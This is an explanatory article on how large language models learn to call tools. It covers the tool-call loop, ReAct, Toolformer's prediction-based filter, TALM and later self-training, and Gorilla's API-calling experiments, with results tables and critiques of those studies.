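# How large language models learn to use tools: fine-tuning, in-context learning and orchestration

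## What a tool call is and where a model can learn to make one

A large language model is a neural network that continues text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a fragment of a word. It produces each token based on all the text before it. Its output depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training and fixed while people use the model. It also depends on the prompt, the text the model receives before it begins, such as instructions, a question, documents or an earlier conversation. The prompt and output together must fit into the context window, the maximum number of tokens the model can take into account at once.

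A language model's fixed weights limit what it can do. Nathan Lambert gives two examples in *Tool Use and Function Calling*, a chapter of a textbook on training language models. A model asked who the president is today can rely only on training data that ends at some past date. A model asked to move all the research papers in a downloads folder and rename them by date can't do it, because it can only output text. In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) found it odd that large models also struggled with exact arithmetic, at which far simpler programs excel. Tools help with such tasks. A tool is any program, service or other model that a language model can ask to run, such as a calculator, a search engine or an image classifier.

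Developers can fine-tune a model to use tools, which means training it further so that its weights change, either on examples to imitate or with rewards for success. With in-context learning, they leave the weights unchanged and put tool descriptions and worked examples, called demonstrations, in the prompt. With orchestration, they build a system in which one model, the controller, splits up a task and assigns the parts to executors, which may be tools or other models.

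### From request to answer

A tool call is a piece of text, in an agreed format, that names a tool and gives its arguments. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* explains the process with a weather service. The developer's application sends the model a question about the weather in Paris, together with a description of the tool. The description contains the tool's name (`get_weather`), a line on what it does, and a schema, which is a machine-readable list of the arguments and their types. The model responds with a tool call that gives Paris as the location. The application extracts the name and the argument, then runs its own code to get a result, say 25 degrees. It then sends a second request containing the description, the question, the call and the result. The model responds with either a sentence for the user or another tool call. The tool's name, its arguments and what it returns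 make up its API, the interface through which software calls it.

"The model never runs anything on its own," according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*. Outside software carries out the calls the model writes, and it can check a call, block it or fail to run it. The model never receives the tool's code, only a description of the tool and whatever text comes back, so correct results, wrong results and error messages all reach it as more tokens in the context. The cycle is the same for tools that the provider runs on its own servers, including web search, though several searches may take place before the developer's application receives anything.

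Longer tasks repeat the cycle many times. The standard pattern for this comes from *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022). Until then, researchers had mostly studied reasoning in words (known as chain-of-thought) separately from taking actions. In ReAct, the model writes a thought and then an action, outside software adds an observation, and the next round begins. Formally, the model chooses at each step from the union of A, the set of actions that the environment accepts, and L, the set of all possible texts. An action from A is carried out outside the model and brings back an observation, while a text from L is a thought, which only adds to the context that later steps can use.

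For factual questions, Yao and colleagues built a deliberately weak Wikipedia tool with three actions. *Search* returned the first five sentences of a page, *lookup* returned the next sentence containing a given phrase, and *finish* ended the task with an answer. They wrote six complete solutions for HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one article, and three for FEVER, a fact-checking test. They put these solutions in the prompt of PaLM-540B, a Google model with 540 billion weights, without training it further.

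On FEVER, ReAct reached 60.9% accuracy, against 58.9% for actions without thoughts and 56.3% for thoughts without actions (chain-of-thought), but on HotpotQA chain-of-thought did slightly better than ReAct, 29.4% to 27.4%. In a sample of answers that the researchers read by hand, invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of chain-of-thought's failures and none of ReAct's. In 23% of ReAct's failures the search had returned nothing useful, and in 47% the reasoning went wrong, sometimes because the model kept repeating the same thought and action. The benefit of thinking between actions was much clearer in a text-based household game that takes many steps, where the best ReAct prompt succeeded in 71% of games and the best prompt without thoughts in 45%.

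Those scores are out of date, but the loop is still in use. *ToolAnchor* (2026) describes an agent that works in the same rounds of thought, action and observation, and is trained to use web search, a Python interpreter and other tools. In *Basics of LLM Tool Use and The Road to Today's Agents*, Lambert says every modern agent follows the pattern of interleaving reasoning and tool calls in one stream of tokens.

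### The decisions inside the loop

A single round of tool use involves several decisions, and a model can be good at some and bad at others. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of systems built from several models, lists four: recognizing that a task needs a tool, selecting the tool, generating valid arguments and using the result. In a loop, the model must also decide when to stop.

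- Whether to call at all. Anthropic advises against tools where the model can answer from its training, as in summarizing or translating, because every call costs at least one extra round trip. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) treats this decision as a subject in itself and tests it on 2,700 tasks in 18 environments. Developers can also take the decision away from the model: OpenAI offers settings that require a call, force one particular tool or rule tools out.
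- Which tool. The choice is not always obvious even among a handful. Toolformer had both a question-answering system and a Wikipedia search. The first returned a short answer, while the second returned passages from which the model had to extract the answer itself.
- Which arguments. They need the right form and the right content. Software can guarantee the form by allowing only output that fits the schema, which OpenAI calls strict mode. No schema can tell whether the user meant Paris in France or Paris in Texas.
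- How to use the result. A search may return a page on the wrong person of the same name, and the model then has to discard it and reformulate the query.
- When to stop. ReAct has its *finish* action. Schick and colleagues allowed at most one call per input, to keep the model from calling tools endlessly without producing an answer. In Anthropic's loop, the application keeps running tools for as long as the model's responses request them.

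Developers of current models train for these decisions and some others. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) lists planning, error handling and memory among the abilities the model's training data had to cover.

### One small request, handled three ways

Suppose 400 of 1,400 participants passed a test, and a reader wants to know the share. It is 28.57%, and a calculator is the obvious tool for working it out.

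Toolformer, a model that Schick and colleagues fine-tuned on text with useful tool calls already inserted, handles this example in their paper. Just after the number 400 in a sentence about the participants, the model writes `Calculator(400 / 1400)` and then an arrow. The arrow signals software to pause text generation, do the division, insert 0.29 and let the model resume. The model then writes that 29% passed. The prompt didn't describe the calculator or demonstrate its use; the model learned to call it, and how to format the call, in training. The model gives 29% rather than a more exact figure because this calculator rounded every result to two decimal places.

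A model with no training on that calculator can still use it if the prompt explains how. The developer might describe a tool named `calculate` that takes an arithmetic expression and returns its value, and might add a demonstration in which a question about 30 people out of 120 leads to the call `calculate("30 / 120")`. Given the question about the 1,400 participants, the model follows the pattern and writes `calculate("400 / 1400")`. The software returns 0.2857, and the model reports about 28.6%. If the developer deletes the description, the model no longer has any information about the tool. If the developer replaces it with a description of a currency converter, the model can use that instead, with no change to its weights. However, the description takes up room in the context window on every request.

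A controller with executors would begin with a plan. *HuggingGPT* (Shen, Song and colleagues, 2023) describes a system in which ChatGPT is the controller and assigns work to other AI models. It writes its plan as a list of tasks, each with a name, an identifying number, the numbers of any tasks it depends on, and its arguments. For the present request, the plan would have one entry, the division, with no dependencies. An executor would carry it out and the controller would turn the result into a sentence. These are far more steps than one division needs, but they make more sense if the two figures appear only in a photograph of a table. The controller would then assign the photograph to a text-recognition model in the first entry and the division to a calculator in the second. The second entry would contain a placeholder, which the software replaces with the numbers once the first executor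 has delivered them.

### Two questions, not three methods

In the first two versions of the example, Toolformer's knowledge of the calculator is in its weights, while the other model's is in its prompt. The third version differs from both because one component plans and others execute. The controller's knowledge of its executors can also be in either its weights or its prompt. Where the knowledge is stored and whether planning is separate from execution are therefore independent questions, which gives four combinations.

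| | Knowledge of the tools in the weights | Knowledge of the tools in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| One model plans and writes each call | Toolformer; ReAct after fine-tuning | ReAct as first prompted |
| A controller plans, executors carry out | Controllers trained for the role | Chameleon; HuggingGPT |

ReAct appears twice in the top row because Yao and colleagues tested it with both prompting and fine-tuning. They prompted the 540-billion-weight version of PaLM, and fine-tuned the 8- and 62-billion-weight versions on 3,000 successful ReAct solutions. When they only prompted the smaller models, ReAct came last of four methods on HotpotQA. After fine-tuning it came first, and the 8-billion model outperformed every method of prompting the 62-billion one. These results come from one dataset and one family of models, so they are weak evidence about which approach is better in general, but they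 show that the knowledge of how to follow the same loop can be in either the prompt or the weights.

The familiar division into fine-tuning, in-context learning and orchestration does not cleanly separate the systems in the bottom right cell. Chameleon is often used as an example of in-context learning and HuggingGPT as an example of orchestration, but both systems combine the two. In *Chameleon*, Lu, Peng and colleagues (2023) prompted a language model with an instruction, descriptions of the available modules, some constraints on their order and a few demonstrations. The model produced a list of module names, such as a text detector followed by a knowledge retriever and two modules that compose the answer, and software ran them in that order. The model was therefore a controller and the modules were its executors, as in orchestration. HuggingGPT's controller learned to write plans from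 an instruction and demonstrations in its prompt, which is in-context learning. The systems differ in what they connect to and how they choose it, but both questions above have the same answers for Chameleon as for HuggingGPT.

Surveys of the field have classified these methods differently for this reason. *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) divides them into prompting, supervised learning and learning from rewards. It has no separate class for orchestration and places Chameleon and HuggingGPT under prompting, as systems that separate planning from execution. This scheme is tidier because it sorts by a single criterion, the source of the learning signal, but some systems are still hard to place. Hu and colleagues count Gorilla as supervised, for example, but its developers both fine-tuned it to call APIs and gave it retrieved documentation at run time,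 so its knowledge of a tool came partly from the weights and partly from the prompt. Hu and colleagues expect production systems to combine all three classes.

The leading models of 2026 routinely rely on both their weights and the prompt to call tools. According to OpenAI's guide, whose examples run on GPT-6 Astra, the software inserts tool descriptions into the prompt "in a syntax the model has been trained on". The model learns in training how to read such descriptions and write calls, and it learns from the prompt which tools are available. Anthropic's model Claude learns about a developer's own tools only from the schema in the prompt. But for a few common operations, such as running shell commands, editing files and controlling a browser, Anthropic publishes fixed schemas and has trained Claude on thousands of successful runs that used those exact schemas. The company says Claude calls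 these tools more reliably than equivalent custom ones and recovers better from errors, but it gives no figures.

The training data reflects the same mixture. Solar Open's developers generated 161,608 simulated examples, totaling about 1.3 billion tokens. In each, the model receives a set of tools and has to break down a goal, choose from the set and fill in the arguments, sometimes with the output of an earlier call. Lambert describes the format as ordinary training data with a list of the available tools added at the top. Developers who release a model for others to run cannot predict which tools its users will connect, so they train it on many different ones.

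## Toolformer: training a model on calls that improve its own predictions

Fine-tuning by imitation requires examples of good tool calls. Before Toolformer, developers either relied on many human-written examples or prepared a model for one task where they already knew which tool it would need. Schick and colleagues wanted to avoid both. Human examples are expensive, and the calls that people find useful may not be the ones that help a model. They had a language model insert candidate calls into ordinary web text, ran all of them, and kept those whose results made the following words easier for the same model to predict. They then fine-tuned the model on the text with those calls included.

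### From web pages to training examples

The starting model was GPT-J, an openly available model with 6.7 billion weights, and the text came from CCNet, a collection of web pages. There were five tools: a calculator, a calendar that returned the current date, a Wikipedia search engine, a translator into English, and a question-answering system called Atlas, which is itself a language model that looks up documents before it answers. The procedure had six steps:

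1. GPT-J proposes calls. Its prompt contains an instruction, a few handwritten demonstrations and a passage from the web. One demonstration takes the sentence "Joe Biden was born in Scranton, Pennsylvania" and inserts the call `QA("Where was Joe Biden born?")` just before "Scranton". For every position in the new passage, software computes the probability that GPT-J would write the marker that opens a call. It keeps up to five positions where this probability exceeds 5%, and GPT-J writes up to five calls at each.
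2. Software runs every call and records the result as text.
3. A filter discards the calls whose results do not help GPT-J predict the next few words.
4. Software inserts the surviving calls and their results into the passages, which otherwise stay exactly as they were.
5. GPT-J trains on these passages by ordinary next-token prediction, with up to 25,000 examples per tool. The fine-tuned model is Toolformer.
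6. In use, software runs each call that Toolformer writes and inserts the result after the arrow, as in the example of the 1,400 participants.

Next-token prediction on such passages trains the model in several decisions at once. The position of a call shows when to call a tool, its name and arguments show what to call, and the words after it show how to use the result.

A calculator isn't useful for most web text, so Schick and colleagues searched for calculator calls only in passages with at least three numbers. For the calendar, they treated the date in a page's web address as the current date, which limited them to the about 18% of pages with a date in the address.

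### The filter

The filter measures how well GPT-J predicts the tokens that really follow a call's position. Let z be some extra text placed in front of the passage, and let p₀ be the probability that the model gives to the first token after the position, p₁ the probability of the second, and so on, each time given z and all the earlier words of the passage. The loss is

L(z) = −(w₀ log p₀ + w₁ log p₁ + w₂ log p₂ + w₃ log p₃ + w₄ log p₄)

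The loss is low when the model assigns high probability to the actual continuation. The first five tokens of the continuation have weights of 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, each divided by 3 so that they add up to one, and later tokens have zero weight. A call's result therefore lowers the loss only if it helps predict those five tokens, which favors calls placed close to where their results are useful.

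The filter compares two losses:

L⁺ = L(call with its result)

L⁻ = the smaller of L(nothing) and L(call without its result)

Toolformer keeps a call if L⁻ − L⁺ is at least a threshold, which was 1.0 for most tools and 0.5 for the calculator and the translator. With natural logarithms, a difference of 1.0 means the call's result made each of the next five tokens about 2.7 times as probable, on a weighted geometric average.

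The second term in L⁻ excludes any improvement that comes from the words of the call alone, since a question can reveal part of its answer. During scoring, the call goes before the whole passage rather than at its eventual position, because GPT-J has not yet trained on text with calls in the middle, and the interruption itself would make its predictions worse.

Schick and colleagues illustrate the filter with the nickname of Pittsburgh. Suppose the passage is "Pittsburgh is also known as the Steel City because of its mills". The candidate call comes just before "the" and contains the question "What other name is Pittsburgh known by?", to which the tool returns "Steel City". The probabilities in this table are invented:

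| Next token | Weight | No call | Call without result | Call with result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.333 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Steel | 0.267 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.80 |
| City | 0.200 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| because | 0.133 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| of | 0.067 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| **Loss** | | 2.04 | 1.82 | 0.69 |

L⁻ is 1.82, the smaller of the first two losses, and L⁺ is 0.69. The difference is about 1.1, so the filter keeps the call. Nearly all of that difference comes from the word "Steel". Suppose GPT-J had also proposed the question "Which country is Pittsburgh in?" The answer, "United States", is correct but doesn't make "Steel" more likely. If the probabilities stay as they were with no call, L⁺ is 2.04. L⁻ can't be higher than that, so the filter discards the call.

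Scores from the web text mostly agree with common sense. A question about the length of the Nile, placed just before the figure, scored 2.08. A calculator call that divided 85 by 23, in a sentence where 85 patients made up 23% of a group, scored −0.02. But the filter only measures whether a call improves prediction, and sometimes a useless call does so or a useful one does so only slightly. A Wikipedia search for the slogan "fast train to success" returned an article about a pop single and still scored 0.92, just short of the threshold. A calendar call before the words "Easter Egg Hunt" scored only 0.33, although Schick and colleagues judged it useful. They also suggest that a few bad calls in the training data help by keeping the model from blindly following every result.

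### Results on GPT-J

Schick and colleagues tested Toolformer on tasks where at least one of the tools should help. The prompts stated the task but did not mention the tools or include examples. For comparison, they fine-tuned a second copy of GPT-J on the same kind of web text without tool calls, and ran Toolformer with tool calls switched off. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on four of the tests. ASDiv has math word problems, T-REx has statements with a missing fact, WebQS has general questions, and Dateset has questions such as what day of the week it was 30 days ago.

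| | ASDiv | T-REx | WebQS | Dateset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 7.5 | 31.9 | 18.5 | 3.9 |
| GPT-J, further trained without calls | 9.6 | 33.2 | 18.4 | 2.9 |
| Toolformer, calls switched off | 14.8 | 34.9 | 18.9 | 5.9 |
| Toolformer | 40.4 | 53.5 | 26.3 | 27.3 |
| GPT-3 (175 billion weights) | 14.0 | 39.8 | 29.0 | 0.8 |

The extra web text accounts for very little of the improvement, since the copy trained on it without calls scored about the same as the original. On ASDiv, Toolformer improved somewhat even with calls switched off, perhaps because its training data included many worked calculations. Most of the gain came from the calculator, which the model called on 97.9% of the math problems.

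Toolformer's scores on factual questions depend heavily on the quality of the tool. On T-REx and two similar tests, Schick and colleagues blocked the Wikipedia search because the test statements came from Wikipedia. Toolformer sent 98.1% of the T-REx statements to a tool, almost always Atlas. On WebQS, they blocked Atlas because it had been trained on a similar set of questions. That left a simple keyword search of Wikipedia, which often returned irrelevant passages, and Toolformer scored lower than GPT-3. The gap was much larger on TriviaQA, another question set, where Toolformer scored 48.8% and GPT-3 scored 65.9%.

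GPT-3 is about 25 times larger than GPT-J, but it had no tools in these tests, and this early version had not been trained to follow instructions. The comparison shows that a small model with a tool can beat a much larger model without one. It gives no evidence that fine-tuning was the best way to connect the tool, because Schick and colleagues did not test either model with the same tools described in the prompt.

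The multilingual results were mixed. The model read a paragraph in English and answered a question written in one of six other languages, which it could translate first. Translation calls helped in all six, but the further training on web text had made the model worse in some of them. Toolformer scored higher than the original GPT-J in Spanish (20.6% to 15.2%) but lower in German (13.5% to 16.5%) and Arabic (3.7% to 8.2%).

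Including calls in the fine-tuning data did not make the model worse at predicting ordinary text. This is usually measured by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts better. With calls switched off, Toolformer had a perplexity of 10.3 on Wikipedia articles and 10.5 on web pages, the same as the copy trained without calls. Further training on web pages, with or without calls, raised perplexity on Wikipedia from the original model's 9.9.

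Schick and colleagues also applied the method to four smaller models from the GPT-2 family, using three of the tools. Models with 124 million and 355 million weights scored about the same with and without tools, and tools began to help at around 775 million. The exception was Wikipedia search, which also helped smaller models, possibly because it is easier to use.

### How the decoding rule changed the number of calls

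The results above depend on a change to how Toolformer generates text. Normally, software picks the most likely token at each step, so a call begins only if its opening marker ranks first. Schick and colleagues instead started a call whenever the marker was among the ten most likely tokens.

| Call allowed when the marker is | T-REx: calls | T-REx: correct | WebQS: calls | WebQS: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
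| never | 0% | 34.9% | 0% | 18.9% |
| the most likely token | 40.3% | 47.8% | 8.5% | 19.3% |
| among the top 3 | 82.8% | 52.9% | 99.3% | 26.3% |
| among the top 10 | 98.1% | 53.5% | 100% | 26.3% |

Under the normal rule, the model was somewhat better than chance at choosing when to call. When it chose not to call, it completed 44.3% of the T-REx statements correctly, compared with 34.9% across all statements when it could not call. It was more likely to skip the tool on facts it already knew, though it still got more than half of the skipped statements wrong. Under the top-ten rule, it made no call on only a few statements and got 22.5% of them right, so it was now skipping the tool on some of the facts it was least likely to know.

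The looser rule produced better scores because a lookup usually helps with the questions in these tests. But Toolformer's stated aim was a model that decides for itself when to call a tool, and the model made hardly any such decisions under the looser rule, which produced the headline scores. The evidence for that ability comes from the normal rule, under which the ability was modest on T-REx and of little use on WebQS, where the model called a tool on only 8.5% of the questions.

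### Limits that follow from the method

Toolformer can't use one tool's output as another tool's input. Its training data contained no examples of this because the calls for each tool were generated separately, and in use it was limited to one call per input. One test had questions about facts that change over time, such as which team a footballer plays for. The natural approach is to get the date from the calendar and then ask Atlas, the question-answering system, about that date, but Toolformer used the calendar on 0.2% of these questions.

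For the same reason, Toolformer can't refine a search. In the training data, the original text continues after a single result, so there are no examples of the model trying another query when a search returns the wrong page. Retrying in this way is a routine part of the ReAct loop.

The filter also passes a slow or expensive call as easily as a fast, free one that improves prediction by the same amount, because its inequality contains only two losses and a threshold.

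Some tools produce few training examples. Even at the lower threshold, more than a million documents yielded only 3,680 examples with calculator calls, compared with 60,974 for Wikipedia search at the higher threshold. A calculator call can pass only if a page states the result of a calculation, the numbers behind it are nearby, and GPT-J writes the right expression. Schick and colleagues suggest repeating the process with the improved model, which might generate better calls.

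The filter also limits which tools a model can learn to use this way. Software has to run each candidate call before scoring it, which is harmless with a calculator but would be reckless with a tool that sends emails or deletes files. The filter would also discard most calls to an email tool, because a confirmation that an email was sent would rarely help predict the next words of a web page.

A stronger starting model needs different tools, as Schick and colleagues found when they repeated parts of the experiment on LLaMA, a Meta model with 7 billion weights. Without tools, LLaMA did better than Toolformer on all three math tests. After LLaMA was trained on its own filtered calls, Atlas raised its T-REx score from 41.8% to 55.5%, but Wikipedia search lowered its TriviaQA score from 60.2% to 57.8%, often by adding irrelevant passages. About half of the original web text produced only 401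 calculator examples, and the trained model never called the calculator.

### Self-training on correct answers

*TALM* (Parisi, Zhao and Fiedel, 2022), a precursor to Toolformer, selected calls differently. It first fine-tuned a model on a small set of demonstrations, 150 for factual questions. The model then attempted a large set of questions with known answers, up to 600 times each, writing a query, receiving the tool's result and giving an answer. Whenever the answer matched the known one, the whole sequence joined the training set for the next round.

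Their smallest model, with 220 million weights and a search tool, did better on factual questions than a model with 3 billion weights and no search tool. But the search was unusually easy, because its index held only the Wikipedia passages that the question set's makers had linked to the questions. Performance rose clearly after one round of self-training and kept rising over three. Parisi and colleagues describe the loop as a special case of reinforcement learning in which an answer is either right or wrong. Later work on training by reward takes this approach much further.

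TALM's filter needs questions with known answers, while Toolformer's can use any text. TALM's filter accepts or rejects a whole attempt based on its answer, so in principle it could handle several calls that build on one another, although Parisi and colleagues tried only one call per question. But a correct answer does not prove that the call was necessary. Toolformer's filter tests this by comparing the model's predictions with and without the call's result.

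Work in 2025 mostly followed TALM in checking answers but no longer needed demonstrations, because ordinary models could by then follow instructions well enough to attempt a call from a short description. In *Self-Training Large Language Models for Tool-Use Without Demonstrations*, Luo, Gema and colleagues (2025) gave the 8-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3 a prompt describing a calculator, a Wikipedia search and a translator. They had the model attempt trivia and school math questions, kept the correct attempts, whether or not they involved a tool, and used them to train an adapter, a small set of added weights. The table shows the percentage of test questions answered correctly. The model was not trained on any questions from the last two sets.

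| | TriviaQA | GSM8K (math) | NQ-Open | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | 77.5 | 63.2 | 41.1 | 31.6 |
| Tools described in the prompt | 75.0 | 58.4 | 38.3 | 33.1 |
| The same, after self-training | 78.9 | 61.3 | 40.6 | 35.3 |

Self-training improved on prompting alone on every test set, but it clearly beat the model without tools only on PopQA, which asks about obscure people and things. Llama 3 already had much of the knowledge the other sets test, so a call could help little and might return a misleading passage. The same pattern appeared with LLaMA and Wikipedia search.

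Luo and colleagues also trained a version only on correct attempts that used a tool. This raised the call rate on math questions from 7.2% to 75.2% and lowered accuracy from 64.2% to 48.6%. The model overused tools because its training data had no examples of answering without one. With the mixed data, the call rate was 5.1% and accuracy was 64.6%.

To select for tool calls that made a difference, they then took questions that the model answered correctly only with tools, and trained it to prefer the correct response to the one it gave without tools. This resembles Toolformer's comparison, applied to answers instead of next-token predictions. It did not work better than prompting alone. The model gained 0.4 points on PopQA but lost between 0.5 and 1.3 points on the other three datasets. The experiment used only one model, three tools and a single round of self-training, so it does not rule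 out the idea.

Self-training has also spread to models that write long chains of reasoning before they answer. *START* (2025) describes a way to get such a model to run code without demonstrations. Software interrupts the reasoning with a hint, such as "Wait, maybe using Python here is a good idea," after which the model often writes a program. The developers scored, filtered and edited the resulting attempts and fine-tuned the model on them. It then solved 66.7% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. *Discovery and Reinforcement of Tool-Integrated Reasoning Chains via Rollout Trees* (2026) applies the same method to smaller models as a baseline. The models made ten attempts at each question, and the researchers kept only the 11,360 attempts that both used a tool and reached the right answer.

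A model can reach a correct answer without working sensibly, so some developers now filter training examples for both. In *Teaching Language Models to Reason with Tools* (2025), researchers added hints by hand to the solutions to 30 competition problems and fine-tuned a model on them. The model then made several attempts at each of 820 further problems. The researchers discarded attempts in which it gave a wrong answer, put off running code or distrusted the code's output. This left 830 examples, including the first 30, for the final round of training.

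These methods still need people to supply the questions. *Tool-R0* (Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues, 2026) removed that requirement too, by using rewards instead of imitation to train one copy of a model to invent tool tasks and another to solve them. The solver scored 92.5% higher than the original model across several tool-use tests.

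## Gorilla: training a model to call APIs from their documentation

Toolformer learned to use five tools, but some developers need a model that can choose among hundreds, many of which do nearly the same job and change between versions. In *Gorilla*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA to do this. They trained one version to recall APIs from its weights and another to read their documentation, so their experiments also compare storing API knowledge in the weights with keeping it in documentation.

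### A dataset of model-loading calls

Patil and colleagues took their APIs from three public hubs where programmers download machine-learning models. Each model has a card, a page that describes what the model does, how to load it and often how accurate it is. In APIBench, the dataset they built from these cards, an API is a line of code that loads a particular model. The dataset has 1,645 APIs, with 94 from Torch Hub, 626 from TensorFlow Hub and 925 from HuggingFace. HuggingFace hosted about 203,000 models at the time, many of them badly documented, so the researchers took the 20 most downloaded in each task category.

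GPT-4 wrote the requests, ten for each API, based on the API's documentation and three of 18 examples that the researchers had written by hand. The researchers told GPT-4 not to name or hint at the API. In one request, a company whose customer is a zoo wants to detect the movement of animals, and the correct call loads an object-detection model. The process produced 16,450 request-call pairs. The researchers used 90% of the HuggingFace pairs and 80% of the others for training, and kept the rest for testing. Each request needs only one call, and the researchers graded the text of that call without running it.

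### Correct, wrong and hallucinated calls

Patil and colleagues checked whether a call was correct by comparing syntax trees, which represent the structure of a piece of code, with the function at the top and its arguments as branches. Running the call would not show whether it was the right one, because more than 40 of the models can classify images and code that loads the wrong one still runs. Comparing the text character by character would be too strict, since programmers can write the same call in several ways.

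Suppose the correct answer to a request is DenseNet-121, an image classifier on Torch Hub, and the model writes this:

`torch.hub.load('pytorch/vision:v0.10.0', 'densenet121', pretrained=True)`

The function is `torch.hub.load`. Its arguments are a repository, a model name and a setting that loads the trained weights. The setting is optional, so the evaluation software ignores it. It looks for an entry in APIBench with the same function, repository and model name, and there are three possible outcomes:

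| Model name in the call | Matching entry in APIBench | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `densenet121` | the one the request calls for | correct |
| `densenet161` | a different one | wrong call |
| `densenet500` (made up) | none | hallucinated call |

The shares of correct, wrong and hallucinated calls add up to 100%. For a later version of the paper, presented at NeurIPS in 2024, Patil and colleagues checked 100 of Gorilla's answers by hand. They judged 78 of the calls correct, the same 78 that the syntax-tree check had marked as correct. Only 72 of the 100 complete programs ran, because some had a correct call but a bug in the surrounding code.

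### What Gorilla gained from fine-tuning

The table shows the percentage of correct calls when the model received only the request and when it also received the correct API's documentation page.

| | Torch Hub: no page | Torch Hub: correct page | HuggingFace: no page | HuggingFace: correct page | TensorFlow Hub: no page | TensorFlow Hub: correct page |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, not fine-tuned | 0 | 16.1 | 0 | 17.7 | 0 | 12.6 |
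| Claude | 18.8 | 63.4 | 6.2 | 77.2 | 9.2 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 48.4 | 66.3 | 16.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 | 95.0 |
| GPT-4 | 38.7 | 66.1 | 19.8 | 85.1 | 18.2 | 55.9 |
| Gorilla | 59.1 | 67.2 | 71.7 | 91.3 | 83.8 | 94.2 |

Without documentation, Gorilla did better than every other model on all three hubs, although far smaller than the commercial ones. On TensorFlow Hub, most of the other models' failures were hallucinated calls. GPT-4 invented 78.7% of its calls there, compared with 5.4% for Gorilla. It often filled in a plausible repository name that didn't exist, or a placeholder such as `your_model_name`.

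Given the correct page of documentation, GPT-3.5 came within two points of Gorilla on Torch Hub and HuggingFace and scored slightly higher on TensorFlow Hub. Much of Gorilla's advantage was therefore knowledge of these particular APIs, which a page of documentation can also supply. Even with the correct page, the original LLaMA rarely produced a valid call. Unlike GPT-3.5, a model of that size and date also needed fine-tuning to learn how to read a page and turn it into a call.

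The pattern is similar for requests that include a condition. For example, Patil and colleagues asked for an image classifier with at least 80% accuracy on a standard test, which only some models on Torch Hub reach. Without documentation, Gorilla met the condition in 47.9% of cases, and each GPT model did in 43.7%. With the correct documentation page, GPT-3.5 reached 69.0% and Gorilla 67.6%.

### Training with the documentation attached

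A model that memorizes APIs has no information about one released after its training. Patil and colleagues addressed this with retriever-aware training. They added the correct API's documentation page to each request in the training data, introduced by the words "Use this API documentation for reference", and left the target answer unchanged. When the model is in use, a retriever finds the page that best matches the request and adds it in the same way.

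The Gorilla scores in the table above come from two separately trained models. One was trained on requests alone and tested without a page, and the other was trained with documentation and tested with the correct page. The next table gives results for both on HuggingFace, including results with two retrievers that each supplied a single page. BM25 ranks pages by the words they share with the request, while GPT-Index uses an OpenAI model to compare meanings.

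| Version of Gorilla | No page | Page from BM25 | Page from GPT-Index | Correct page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without documentation | 71.7 | 11.3 | 28.1 | 45.6 |
| Trained with documentation | 0 | 17.0 | 47.5 | 91.3 |

The version trained without documentation became less accurate whenever a page was added to the request, even the correct one, because it had not been trained to use documentation. When the page came from BM25, which often retrieved the wrong one, accuracy fell from 71.7% to 11.3%.

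The version trained with documentation performed very well when given the correct page, but without a page it scored 0 on all three hubs and hallucinated nearly all of its calls. Both versions had trained on the same requests and answers. This one probably failed because the attached page contained the answer in every training example, so the model could learn to copy the call without learning which API suits which request.

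The results do not support the claim by Patil and colleagues, in the NeurIPS version, that the method also teaches a model to judge the retriever and ignore an irrelevant page. They describe training the model with the correct page attached, which would give it no practice at rejecting a wrong one, and it scored only 17.0% with BM25 as the retriever. Training on a mixture of correct and incorrect pages might teach the model to do this, but the experiments do not include that comparison.

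Which version was more accurate depended on the retriever. With GPT-Index, the better of the two retrievers tested, the version trained with documentation reached 47.5% accuracy on HuggingFace and 65.0% on TensorFlow Hub. The version trained without documentation reached 71.7% and 83.8% with no retriever. On Torch Hub the two were about equal. Training with documentation could give higher accuracy if retrieval was good enough, but the retrievers of 2023 were not.

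Documentation can also help Gorilla keep up when an API changes, which these scores don't measure because the APIs in the test did not change. Patil and colleagues illustrate this with a request to remove the background from an image. When they edited the documentation to name a newer model or a different repository, Gorilla's call changed to match. They don't report how often this works.

### Weaknesses in the comparison

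Patil and colleagues divided the dataset by request, not by API. Since each API had ten requests and most of them went into training, almost every API in the test also appeared in the training data. When Gorilla is given no documentation, the test measures whether it can match a new request to an API it saw in training, which is much easier than using a new API. GPT-4 and the other models compared with Gorilla were not trained on this dataset.

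The scoring on HuggingFace also differed between models. APIBench contains fewer than 1% of the models on that hub, so a rival could name a suitable model that the dataset lacked. To avoid penalizing this, the researchers checked only whether the rivals chose the right task category, while Gorilla had to name the right model. The easier standard can't explain Gorilla's large lead when no documentation was provided, but it may have made GPT-3.5 look closer to Gorilla than it was when both were given the correct page. On the other two hubs, where all models were scored the same way, GPT-3.5 was just as close.

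The Torch Hub scores are also imprecise because they are based on only 188 requests, a fifth of 940. Each request changes a score by about half a percentage point, so differences of a few points could easily be due to chance.

The main tables are the same in the NeurIPS version, but a new table conflicts with them. Patil and colleagues added it to test whether three demonstrations in the prompt could replace fine-tuning:

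| Correct calls, no documentation | HuggingFace | Torch Hub | TensorFlow Hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, no demonstrations | 19.8 | 54.3 | 18.2 |
| GPT-4, three demonstrations | 26.3 | 75.8 | 77.4 |
| Gorilla, no demonstrations | 58.1 | 75.8 | 83.8 |

In the main results, Gorilla scored 71.7% on HuggingFace and 59.1% on Torch Hub, and GPT-4 scored 38.7% on Torch Hub. The paper doesn't explain the differences. The new table also lists GPT-3.5 with demonstrations as making 73.1% correct and 72.6% hallucinated calls on Torch Hub, which is impossible because the paper's definitions don't allow a call to be both.

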